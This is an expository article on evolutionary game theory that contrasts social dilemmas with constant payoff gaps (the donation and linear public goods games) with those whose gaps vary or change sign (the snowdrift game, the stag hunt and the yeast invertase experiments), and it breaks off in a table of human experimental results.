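# Social dilemmas in which the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors varies: the snowdrift game and the collective risk game

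## Social dilemmas in which the payoff gap is constant

In a social dilemma, individuals gain by withholding effort from one another, although all of them would be better off if nobody withheld it. Evolutionary game theory studies how such behaviour changes over time, when people copy others who earn more or when organisms that earn more leave more offspring. In models with only two behaviours, cooperation (bearing a cost that benefits others) and defection (not bearing it), the direction of change depends on the payoff gap, which is the average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors in a population with a given share of each. Cooperation spreads when the gap is positive and declines when it is negative.

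In two of the most familiar models, the donation game and the linear public goods game, cooperators earn less than defectors by the same amount however many people cooperate. In others, such as the snowdrift game and the collective risk game, cooperators earn more than defectors in some populations and less in others. The constant case is simple partly because the payoff gap does not vary and partly just because it never changes sign, and these two reasons are easy to confuse.

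### Two players, four payoffs

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tested it in early 1950 by persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about two prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

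Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Four letters stand for what a player can earn:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting earns T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does (defection "dominates" cooperation). Yet two defectors earn only P each, while two cooperators earn R each.

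Now put the game into a very large population in which pairs form at random, and let x be the fraction of cooperators. Any player meets a cooperator with probability x. A cooperator therefore earns Rx + S(1 − x) on average, a defector earns Tx + P(1 − x), and the payoff gap is

g(x) = (R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x).

R − T is what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when the partner cooperates, and S − P is the same gain when the partner defects. The payoff gap is the average of the two, weighted by how common cooperators and defectors are.

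To get from payoffs to change over time, the model needs a rule for how behaviour spreads. One simple rule, which Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, use to derive the standard equation, goes like this. An individual picks a random role model and copies it with a probability of one half, plus or minus an amount proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Copying changes the population only when a cooperator and a defector happen to meet, which occurs in proportion to x(1 − x). In those meetings, switches to cooperation outnumber switches to defection in proportion to the gap. With a suitable unit of time, then,

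dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. It can also describe biological evolution, with strategies spreading by reproduction instead of copying. The fraction of cooperators stays constant at x = 0, at x = 1, and at any value in between where g(x) = 0, which is called a mixed equilibrium. A mixed equilibrium is stable if the gap changes from positive to negative as x increases through it, because x then returns to the equilibrium after a small change in either direction. It is unstable if the gap changes from negative to positive.

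The evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into general use in 1973, is an older idea that can be applied without the replicator equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a strategy as evolutionarily stable if it does better against itself than any rival does against it. If a rival ties, the strategy must do better against the rival than the rival does against itself. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable because defectors in a population of defectors earn P, while a lone cooperator earns S, which is less. Cooperation is not, because a lone defector among cooperators earns T, which is more than the R that the cooperators earn. For games with two strategies, the stable resting points of the replicator equation are also the evolutionarily stable ones, so it matters little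 which approach one uses.

### The donation game and equal gains from switching

In the donation game a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c > 0, and a defector does nothing. So R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In a population with a fraction x of cooperators, everyone receives help with probability x. Cooperators average bx − c and defectors average bx. The gap is

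g(x) = −c.

The payoff gap does not depend on the benefit, because partners meet at random and so cooperators and defectors receive help equally often. They differ only in the cost that cooperators bear. With c = 1, cooperation declines exactly as fast when the benefit is 100 as when it is 2, although full cooperation is worth 99 to each player in the first case and only 1 in the second.

Which two-player games have this property? Collecting the terms in x gives

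g(x) = (S − P) + (R − S − T + P)x,

which is the bracket that Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, place in their two-strategy replicator equation. The gap is constant exactly when the coefficient of x is zero, that is, when R + P = S + T. Another way to write the condition is T − R = P − S: a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains the same amount whether the partner cooperates or defects. Hence its name, equal gains from switching. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) cites the donation game as a commonly used instance.

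Under the replicator equation, every prisoner's dilemma with a constant payoff gap is equivalent to a donation game. In a prisoner's dilemma with equal gains from switching, let c = T − R and b = T − P. Subtracting P from all four payoffs turns R, S, T and P into b − c, −c, b and 0, which are the payoffs of the donation game. This subtraction does not change the gap between cooperators and defectors, so the replicator dynamics stay the same.

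A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each can keep their cap or give it away. If each player values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k above 1, then P = V, R = kV, S = 0 and T = V + kV, so R + P equals S + T. Although neither player sets out to make a donation, giving a cap away loses a player V and receiving one gains them kV, and these effects add because the value of one cap does not depend on having the other.

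A constant payoff gap means that a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own act and another that depends on the partner's. Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, states that pairwise interactions with additive payoffs can produce only prisoner's dilemmas or harmony games (games in which cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does). This is because cooperating changes a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, so it is either always the better choice or never is.

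### The linear public goods game

The public goods game extends the donation game to groups. Each of N players contributes either c or nothing to a common pool. The pool is then multiplied by a factor F and divided equally among all N players, whether or not they contributed.

Suppose that k of a player's N − 1 co-players contribute. If the player contributes too, the pool holds (k + 1)c, and the player ends up with (k + 1)Fc/N − c. If not, the player gets kFc/N. The difference is the gain from switching,

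d_k = Fc/N − c = c(F/N − 1),

and k has disappeared from it. A contributor recovers F/N of each unit paid in, and the contributions of the others come in whatever the player does. For the game to be a social dilemma F must lie between 1 and N. With F above 1, a group of contributors earns c(F − 1) each and a group of defectors earns nothing. With F below N, each contribution returns less to the contributor than it cost. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) puts the same quantity as a net cost, c(1 − F/N), which a player saves by defecting whatever the co-players do.

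The step from this gain to the payoff gap takes one more formula, and it holds for any game between cooperators and defectors in randomly formed groups. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, collect the gains d_0, d_1, ..., d_(N−1) into a list, the gain sequence. In an infinite population with a fraction x of cooperators, the chance that exactly k of the N − 1 co-players cooperate is binomial, and so

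g(x) = Σ C(N−1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(N−1−k) d_k,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to N − 1 and C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k co-players out of N − 1. The gap is a weighted average of the gains from switching. The weights shift as x changes, but if every d_k is the same number this makes no difference, and the average is that number too. In the linear public goods game, therefore, g(x) = c(F/N − 1) for every x.

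The payoff gap stays constant as the number of cooperators changes, but it widens as the group grows because the contributor's own share of the return shrinks. With F = 3 and c = 1, the gap is −0.4 in groups of five, −0.7 in groups of ten and −0.97 in groups of a hundred.

### Three differences that look alike

A defector's advantage in a public goods game can mean any of three things. One is the within-group difference, which is a cooperator's payoff minus that of a defector in the same group. In a group of five, suppose two members each contribute c = 1 and the pool of 2 is multiplied by F = 3 to make 6. Each member receives 1.2, so the two contributors are left with 0.2 and the three defectors with 1.2. The within-group difference is therefore −1. It equals −c in any group that contains both types, because all members receive the same share and only the cooperators contribute.

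Suppose instead that one of the two contributors defects. The pool of 1 becomes 3 and each member receives 0.6, so her payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Her gain from switching from defection to cooperation is therefore −0.4. The gap c(F/N − 1) between the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors across the whole population is also −0.4. For instance, at x = 0.5 a player has two contributing co-players on average, so cooperators average 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and defectors average 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

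The within-group difference is much larger because a defector has one more contributing co-player than a cooperator in the same group. In the group with two contributors, the cooperator has one contributing co-player and the defector has two. The extra contribution is worth 0.6 to the defector, which increases the gap from 0.4 to 1. Across a large population, random grouping gives cooperators and defectors the same number of contributing co-players on average, so the gap between them reflects only their own acts.

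The within-group difference and the payoff gap can even have opposite signs. Let F be 6 in the same group of five. A contributor still earns 1 less than every defector in her group. But each unit contributed now returns 1.2 to the contributor, so the payoff gap is +0.2, and cooperators take over the population even though they earn less than defectors in every mixed group. Evidence that free-riders earn more within their groups is therefore not enough to conclude that free-riding spreads. The two quantities also differ in the collective risk game, in which a group that misses a common target may lose everything. Under the payoff functions in Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, the within-group difference is constant, but the payoff gap varies with the number of cooperators.

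The distinction fades in very large groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma draws the public goods game as two parallel lines, one for cooperating and one for defecting, with the whole contribution as the vertical distance between them. The lines can be read either as what one player would earn from each choice or as what cooperators and defectors actually earn. According to the entry, both readings are possible only when there are many players. The numbers above fit this, since the large group's −0.97 is close to −1 and the small group's −0.4 is not.

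Finite populations bring the difference back. In a population of Z individuals who form groups at random, a defector draws co-players from a pool that contains one more cooperator than a cooperator's pool does, because nobody can be their own co-player. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, work out the gap for a population with j cooperators. In the notation used here it is

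δ_j = −c[1 − F(Z − N)/(N(Z − 1))].

The payoff gap does not depend on j, so it is still constant. For the group of five, it is −0.42 when Z = 100, −0.67 when Z = 10, and −1 when Z = 5. When Z = 5, the group is the entire population, so the payoff gap equals the within-group difference. The gap is also constant in the donation game, where it equals −(c + b/(Z − 1)).

### What a constant gap buys

Write g for the constant value. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = gx(1 − x), the logistic equation of population biology, and it has an explicit solution. If x₀ is the fraction of cooperators at the start, then at time t

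x(t) = x₀e^(gt) / (1 − x₀ + x₀e^(gt)).

Over a time t, a constant payoff gap g multiplies the ratio of cooperators to defectors by e^(gt). At a gap of −0.4, this ratio halves about every 1.7 units of time, and a population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators falls to 1 per cent after about 23 units.

Traulsen and Hauert call selection constant when each type's fitness does not depend on the composition of the population. Payoffs in the donation game do depend on it, since both types earn less as cooperators become rarer. But both lose the same amount, so the shares of the two types change as they would under constant selection, and one could not tell from the shares alone that the players were interacting.

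There is also no mixed equilibrium unless g = 0, because gx(1 − x) is otherwise zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. If g = 0, every composition is an equilibrium and only chance changes the population. Otherwise, the sign of g determines the outcome from any mixed starting point. In the linear public goods game, defection takes over when F < N and cooperation takes over when F > N. In finite populations, a constant gap also gives a closed formula for the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single cooperator eventually takes over the population.

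The outcome of a constant-gap game is also fairly insensitive to the details of the model. Hauert and Miękisz consider what happens if the two individuals who compare payoffs have also played against each other, as neighbours on a network normally do. A cooperator has then helped the person she compares herself with. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and four partners each, this widens the gap from −1 to −1.75, and the only effect is that cooperators vanish sooner. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, the same change moves the equilibrium and can remove it.

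### Varying is not the same as changing sign

Most prisoner's dilemmas do not have equal gains from switching. Take R = 2, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and the payoff gap is

g(x) = −2x − (1 − x) = −1 − x.

The payoff gap runs from −1 when cooperators are rare to −2 when nearly everyone cooperates, so defectors earn more at every level of cooperation. The same is true of any prisoner's dilemma in a large population, because the gap is an average of R − T and S − P, which are both negative. Duong and colleagues (2025) note that the gap stays negative in finite populations too.

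Many authors require R to exceed (T + S)/2, so that two players who meet repeatedly do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. With these payoffs, R equals (T + S)/2, so taking turns does exactly as well. This is irrelevant for a single encounter in a population. The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 satisfy the strict requirement and have the same gap, −1 − x.

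Variation in the gap changes how long the decline in cooperators takes, though not the outcome. The fall from 99 per cent cooperators to 1 per cent takes about 9.2 units of time at a constant gap of −1, and about 6.6 at a gap of −1 − x, because the decline starts twice as fast.

A more serious difference is that a flat payment to cooperators can make a varying gap change sign as x changes, which it can never do to a constant gap. Suppose an institution pays every cooperator an amount θ. In the public goods game with gap −0.4, the gap becomes θ − 0.4, which is positive at every x if θ is above 0.4 and negative at every x if θ is below 0.4. In the prisoner's dilemma just described, the gap becomes θ − 1 − x. A payment of 1.5 then puts cooperators ahead when they are in the minority and behind when they are in the majority, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. Full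 cooperation requires a payment of at least 2.

Rewards that vary with the number of cooperators can make the payoff gap change sign even in a game where it is otherwise constant. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023), all members of a group pay into a reward fund, which is enlarged and shared among the group's cooperators. A lone cooperator receives the whole fund, while in a fully cooperative group each member receives 1/N of it. With N = 5, F = 3, c = 1 and an enlarged fund of 0.2 per group member, the gap falls from +0.6 when cooperators are very rare to −0.2 when everyone cooperates, passing through zero at about 48 per cent cooperators.

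According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma, Brennan and Brooks argue that public goods seldom have a constant gap. If each further unit of a public good is worth less than the one before, a contribution is worth less the more people already contribute, but its cost stays the same, so the incentive to defect grows with the number of cooperators. They think this matters for policy because rewards and sanctions have to match the incentive they are meant to offset. The argument seems right for goods like clean air or street lighting, where the first contributions make the most difference. It does not by itself show that the gap changes sign, which depends on whether the first contributions are worth more to the contributor than they cost.

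### Three classes of game

Games between cooperators and defectors thus fall into three classes: those with a constant gap, those with a gap that varies but keeps one sign, and those with a gap that changes sign. For two players there is a convenient map. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, sets R = 1 and P = 0 and writes S = u and T = 1 + v, so that every symmetric two-player dilemma becomes a point on a plane. The payoff gap is then

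g(x) = u − (u + v)x,

a straight line that starts at u when cooperators are rare and ends at −v when they are common. Its two ends settle everything. Leaving aside ties, where u or v is zero:

| Payoff gap | Position on the plane | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | u + v = 0 | Donation game with b = 2, c = 1: gap −1 | One type takes over |
| Varies, one sign | u and v have opposite signs, u + v ≠ 0 | R = 2, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1: gap −1 − x | One type takes over |
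| Changes sign | u and v have the same sign | Stag hunt with a hare worth 0.4: gap x − 0.4 | A stable mixture, or a result that depends on the start |

The donation games form a half-line inside the quadrant of the plane that contains the prisoner's dilemmas (u negative, v positive). Almost any small change to the payoffs moves a game off that line, so the gap is no longer constant, but defection still wins unless the change is large enough to move the game out of the quadrant.

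In the third class, the outcome depends on the direction in which the gap changes sign as cooperators become more common. When u and v are both positive, as in the snowdrift game, the gap goes from positive to negative. Each type does well when it is rare, so the two coexist. When u and v are both negative, as in the stag hunt, the gap goes from negative to positive. Two hunters can catch a stag worth 1 only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If a hare is worth 0.4, cooperation takes over when more than 40 per cent of the population cooperate at the outset and dies out when fewer do.

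Larger groups fall into the same three classes, and a single adjustment to the public goods game is enough to pass through all of them. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) lets the multiplication factor rise or fall in a straight line with the number of contributors. Say that it goes from F − s for a lone contributor to F + s when everyone contributes. The gap is then (c/N)(F − s − N + 4sx), and with N = 5, F = 3 and c = 1:

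- At s = 0 the gap is −0.4, the linear game again.
- At s = 0.5 it is −0.5 + 0.4x. It shrinks from −0.5 to −0.1 as cooperators become common, but defection still wins everywhere.
- At s = 1 it is −0.6 + 0.8x, and cooperation takes over from any starting point above 75 per cent.
- At s = −2.5, where returns fall steeply, it is 0.1 − 2x, and a stable 5 per cent of the population cooperate.

For these numbers, defection wins outright whenever s is between −2 and 2/3, so returns can depend considerably on the number of contributors without changing the outcome from that of the linear game.

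The classes are defined by the payoff gap, which is an average, rather than by the individual gains from switching, and the difference matters in groups of more than two. In a game where the group needs a certain number of contributors to obtain anything, a player gains by contributing only when exactly one more contributor is needed, so the gain sequence changes sign twice. But Peña and colleagues show that if the cost of contributing is high enough, the gap stays negative for every x. Such a game is classed with the prisoner's dilemma, even though defection is not always a player's best choice.

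## The two-player snowdrift game

Two drivers heading in opposite directions meet a snowdrift that blocks the road between them. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road takes work that costs c, with b > c > 0. If both shovel, they halve the work and earn b − c/2 each. If only one shovels, both still get home, but the shoveller earns b − c and the other driver earns b. If neither shovels, nobody gets home and both earn 0.

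| | The other shovels | The other stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel (cooperate)** | b − c/2 | b − c |
| **Stay in the car (defect)** | b | 0 |

*Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007) traces the snowdrift story to a 1986 book by Robert Sugden. The game differs from the donation game in two ways. A donor's sacrifice benefits only the other player, whereas a shoveller opens the road for herself as well. One shoveller is also enough to open the road, so a second only lightens the work.

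What a driver gains by shovelling therefore depends on the other driver. If the other stays in the car, shovelling gains b − c, which is positive. If the other is already shovelling, joining in loses c/2. In a large population that forms pairs at random, with a fraction x of cooperators, the payoff gap is the average of these two gains:

g(x) = (b − c)(1 − x) − (c/2)x = (b − c) − x(b − c/2).

The gap falls in a straight line from b − c, when almost nobody shovels, to −c/2, when almost everybody does. It passes through zero at

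x* = (b − c)/(b − c/2),

and because it goes from positive to negative there, the mixture is stable.

### Half the drivers shovel

If b = 3 and c = 2, the four payoffs are 2, 1, 3 and 0, the gap is 1 − 2x, and the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. At this mixture, a cooperator earns 2 when it meets another cooperator and 1 when it meets a defector, which averages 1.5. A defector earns 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1.5. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with either 1 per cent or 99 per cent cooperators comes within five percentage points of the mixture after about 7.8 units of time.

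Everyone would earn 2 if everyone shovelled, so the mixture wastes a quarter of what the population could have. The waste has a single source. Whenever at least one driver shovels, the pair together earns 2b − c, no matter who does the work. Nothing is lost until two defectors meet, which happens with probability (1 − x)². The average payoff in the population is thus

(b − c/2)[1 − (1 − x)²],

and at half cooperators a quarter of the pairs stay stuck.

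This formula also shows that a few defectors do little harm. When 10 per cent of players defect, only one pair in a hundred fails to get home. But defectors then earn 0.8 more than cooperators, so they spread, and the damage grows with the square of their share of the population.

The payoff gap is zero in the mixture even though a defector earns more than a cooperator in every pair that contains one of each. The within-group difference, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's, is −c, here −2, regardless of the population's composition. Cooperators make up for it because they are never in a pair where nobody shovels.

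### Harder snow

The story still makes sense if the work costs more than getting home is worth. For c between b and 2b, a driver would rather stay put than clear the road alone, since b − c is now negative, but two drivers who share the work still come out ahead. The payoffs then have the order of a prisoner's dilemma. Once c exceeds 2b, even shared work is not worth doing, and, as Hauert and Miękisz point out, the dilemma disappears because both drivers prefer mutual defection. With b = 3:

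| Cost c | Payoff gap | Stable share of cooperators | Average payoff there | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 2.5x | 80% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 − 2x | 50% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 − 1.55x | 6% | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| 4 | −1 − x | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | −4 + 0.5x | 0% | 0 | −0.5 |

As c rises towards b, the stable share of cooperators falls continuously to zero, and it stays there once c exceeds b and the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff gap still varies with the share of cooperators in that prisoner's dilemma. It would be constant only if b − c/2 were zero, but then full cooperation would earn no more than full defection, so the two-player game would no longer be a social dilemma.

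The definition of b varies between papers, so a reader comparing thresholds has to check it first. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper on combining kin selection with reciprocity, each driver receives b/2 from an open road, so the prisoner's dilemma range runs from c = b/2 to c = b.

### Hawk-dove, chicken and the stag hunt

Biologists knew the ranking T > R > S > P from the hawk-dove game before anyone illustrated it with a snowdrift. Two animals contest a prize worth v. Two doves share it and get v/2 each. A dove retreats from a hawk and gets 0, while the hawk takes v. Two hawks fight, and each is equally likely to win v or lose w through injury, for an average of (v − w)/2. If w > v, the stable share of doves is 1 − v/w.

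Hauert and Miękisz call the snowdrift game formally equivalent to hawk-dove, while Kümmerli and colleagues write that the two games rank their payoffs in the same order but differ in payoff structure. If v = c and w = 2b − c, adding b − c to each of the four hawk-dove payoffs gives exactly those of the snowdrift game, so the two populations behave identically. On this reading, the prize the drivers compete for is being spared the work. The games still differ in interpretation, because a dove gives way to a rival, whereas a shoveller produces something that both drivers want.

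In the game of chicken, two people drive straight at each other. Whoever swerves loses face, but a crash is worse. Chicken is defined only by the ranking of its payoffs, so R need not equal the average of T and S, as it always does in the snowdrift game. This means that full cooperation may not give the highest average payoff. For example, suppose T = 7, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. When a fraction x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1 − 5x more than defectors, so the population settles at 20 per cent cooperators, where both groups earn 1.4 on average. Full cooperation would give everyone 3, but a population with 80 per cent cooperators would average 3.2.

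The stag hunt has a different ranking, R > T ≥ P > S, and its payoff gap changes sign in the opposite direction. Hunters do best by matching their partner's choice, whereas drivers at a snowdrift do best by choosing the opposite. If a shock halves the number of cooperators in a snowdrift population, the remaining cooperators earn more than the defectors and their share recovers. The same shock can push a population of stag hunters below its tipping point (40 per cent in the earlier example), after which cooperation dies out. Stag hunters who start above the tipping point reach full cooperation and lose no payoff, while drivers at a snowdrift never reach this outcome.

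### Greed and fear

Social scientists often split the temptation to defect into two parts. Greed is T − R, what a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Fear is P − S, what a player saves by defecting when the partner defects too. They are the gains from switching with their signs reversed, so

g(x) = −[greed × x + fear × (1 − x)].

| Game | Greed | Fear | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
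| Donation game, b = 2, c = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Snowdrift, b = 3, c = 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2x |
| Same story, c = 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 − x |
| Stag hunt, hare worth 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | x − 0.4 |

A snowdrift game has greed but no fear, because a driver whose partner will not dig does better by digging. A stag hunt has fear but no greed. In a prisoner's dilemma both are positive, and they are equal exactly when the payoff gap is constant, as in the donation game. An experiment that uses only the donation game therefore cannot show which of the two makes people defect.

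### Is it a social dilemma?

Whether the snowdrift game belongs among the social dilemmas at all depends on the definition. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, set two conditions: each person earns more by defecting than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, and everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. Jagers, Harring and colleagues (2019), in *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, still build on this definition, which they call seminal. It leads to a short argument against the snowdrift game:

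1. In a social dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the others do.
2. A driver whose partner stays in the car earns b − c by shovelling and 0 by staying put.
3. Since b exceeds c, defecting does not pay more in that case.
4. So the snowdrift game is not a social dilemma.

Only the opening premise is open to dispute, since the rest is arithmetic. The premise has some merit. If defecting pays more whatever others do, we can predict that everyone defects without assuming anything about players' beliefs. The condition also suited the experiments of the time. In one of them, each of five players either keeps $8 or gives $3 to each of the other four. Keeping pays $8 more however many others give, yet all five earn $12 if everyone gives and only $8 if everyone keeps. Dawes calls games with this constant difference uniform, and most of the experiments he reviews used them. His condition also allows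 the difference to vary in size, but not in sign.

Other writers start from the bad outcome instead. Weber and Messick quote the sociologist Peter Kollock, for whom social dilemmas are situations where "individual rationality leads to collective irrationality": people act reasonably and all end up worse off than they might have been. With b = 3 and c = 2, the argument in favour runs:

1. A game is a social dilemma if individually reasonable behaviour leaves everyone worse off than they could be.
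2. Drivers who copy whoever earns more end up in the mixture, where everyone averages 1.5.
3. If all of them shovelled, everyone would earn 2.
4. So the snowdrift game is a social dilemma.

The weak point is the step from reasonable behaviour to the mixture. Suppose there are two drivers, and one shovels while the other sits in the car. The shoveller earns 1 and would get 0 by stopping. The other earns 3 and would get 2 by helping. Neither has a reason to change. The outcome is unfair, but together they earn 4, as much as if both had shovelled. Kümmerli and colleagues justify calling the game a social dilemma by saying that defecting on a cooperator lowers the group's total payoff, but in the two-player game the total falls only when both defect.

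Whether the game is a dilemma therefore depends on whether the drivers can settle who shovels. They could follow a convention, such as that whoever is facing uphill shovels. Drivers who faced uphill half the time would then average 2, without anyone acting against their own interest. In a population that pairs up at random and has no such roles, the mixture is the only stable state, and drivers average less than 2.

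The weaker definition seems better for populations of that kind. Under Dawes's definition, the drivers in the table above face a social dilemma when the work costs 4 but not when it costs 2.9. Yet at a cost of 2.9 only 6 per cent shovel, and each driver earns 1.36 less than under full cooperation. At a cost of 4 nobody shovels, and each driver earns only 1 less. Whether c exceeds b changes what a single driver should do, but it is a poor guide to how badly the population does.

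Many theorists take a middle position. Doebeli and Hauert, in a review of models based on the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, treat both as social dilemmas, and *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes the snowdrift game as a weaker form of one because defection is no longer dominant. *Why humans might help strangers* calls it a mistake to assume that every social dilemma has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers who assume this look for kinship, repetition or assortment to explain cooperation, which needs none of them in a snowdrift game. Jagers and colleagues keep Dawes's definition for "proper" social dilemmas but include other situations among collective action problems, on the grounds that all of them require some people to act against their short-term interest. In the snowdrift game, though, self-interest alone takes the population from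 no cooperation to the mixture x*, and only cooperation beyond that level requires sacrifice.

Peña and Nöldeke propose a more formal framework, which *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) extends to arguments between debaters. An action counts as cooperative if everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection and if one player's cooperation never hurts another. A game with such an action is a cooperative dilemma if it has a stable state whose average payoff is below the best possible. The only two-player cooperative dilemmas are the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt.

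Because this definition depends on stable states, it leaves out some larger games in which players are sometimes tempted to defect. In one three-player game, for example, cooperating changes a player's payoff by 1 when neither of the others cooperates, by −0.2 when one does, and by 1 when both do. The payoff gap never falls below 0.4, so cooperators take over from any starting point and no conflict remains, although a definition that required only some temptation would include the game. The same approach also shows that, as long as cooperation never hurts anyone else, a stable state may have too little cooperation but never too much, because people who weigh only their own gain ignore what others would receive.

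### Yeast that share their sugar

Brewer's yeast can live on sucrose, but it prefers the simpler sugars glucose and fructose. It gets them by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose near the cell wall. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a cell captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases, and the rest drifts off to its neighbours. Making invertase uses up a cell's resources, so it looks altruistic.

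Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) tested this by creating strains that make no invertase and letting them compete with producers. In most cases the culture converged to an equilibrium that contained both strains. *Games microbes play*, Gore's conference abstract on the work, reports that in well-mixed cultures whichever strain was rare outgrew the common one. This is expected if the payoff gap falls through zero, and could not happen if the gap were constant.

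Gore and colleagues explain the result by benefits that do not rise in proportion to the sugar. In a simple model, sugar is measured in units of one producer's output, and each producer keeps 1 per cent of its sugar while all cells share the rest evenly. When a fraction x of the cells are producers, a non-producer gets 0.99x and a producer gets 0.99x + 0.01, but making invertase lowers a producer's growth by 0.02. If growth is proportional to sugar, the difference between a producer's growth and a non-producer's is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 at every x, and producers die out. If growth instead rises with the square root of sugar, the first traces matter most. A producer's extra 0.01 of sugar then adds 0.1 to its growth when there is almost no other sugar, but only 0.005 when all cells are producers. The population settles at about 6 per cent producers, where this gain equals the 0.02 lost to making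 invertase.

The same model gives a different game if the numbers change. Above a cost of 0.1 producers always lose, and below 0.005 they always win. Gore and colleagues also found that yeast can be in a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game, or a situation where producers take over, depending on the cost of invertase and the share of sugar captured. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* later set out to reproduce these outcomes from a model of the cell's metabolism. In the square-root model, if producers keep 2 per cent of their sugar instead of 1, their stable share of the population rises from 6 to about 25 per cent. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports an effect in the same direction, also in yeast.

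Ordinary yeast cells cooperate conditionally. Glucose suppresses their production of invertase, so they make the enzyme mainly when other cells are not already supplying glucose. *Games microbes play* describes this as the best strategy for a snowdrift game, since it amounts to shovelling only when the other driver stays in the car.

Later work has questioned whether a mixture of cooperators and defectors harms the group. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that yeast did not do best when every cell made invertase, and Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, reports that a mixed culture gave the largest yield. As Science News' *Doing their part by not doing their part* explains, producers on their own make a lot of the enzyme and consume their food quickly and less efficiently than they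 could. Non-producers slow this down by taking up the surplus glucose. The model predicts that a mixture benefits the group when organisms waste abundant resources, cannot foresee how much cooperation is needed, and get a larger share of the resources if they cooperate.

If that is right, an extra producer can hurt its neighbours, and the guarantee that a stable mixture never has too much cooperation no longer applies. But the size of the benefit may depend on conditions. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* describes a follow-up by Sanchez and Gore in which mixed populations grew to about the same size as producer-only populations but were less likely to survive stress. The harm from free-riding therefore appeared only when conditions worsened. Models that hold population size constant, as the replicator equation does, would not capture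 this harm.

It is also unclear whether yeast plays this game outside the laboratory. Meadows puts the proportion of strains that make no invertase at about a tenth. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains from natural habitats and found that all of them made it. If a tenth of wild strains made none, the chance of finding no such strain in 110 independent draws would be about one in 100,000. Related strains are not independent draws, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile. Bozdag and Greig suggest that differences in invertase production may instead reflect how much sucrose there is locally. In support of this, the only unusual strains they found came from sugary nectar and made more of the enzyme. The experiment by Gore and colleagues remains good evidence that living cells can have a payoff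 gap that changes sign, but it is much weaker evidence that this explains variation in nature.

### People in both games

Kümmerli and colleagues compared how people behave in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. They recruited 96 students at the University of Lausanne, 38 women and 58 men, and divided them into 48 anonymous pairs. 24 pairs played each game. Each pair played twelve rounds but believed that the game could end after any of them. Players held up a card marked C or D and received their winnings in Monopoly money. The four highest earners in each game won between 10 and 40 Swiss francs.

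| | R | S | T | P | Payoff gap | Predicted cooperation (single round) | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 300 | −100 | 400 | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0.29 |
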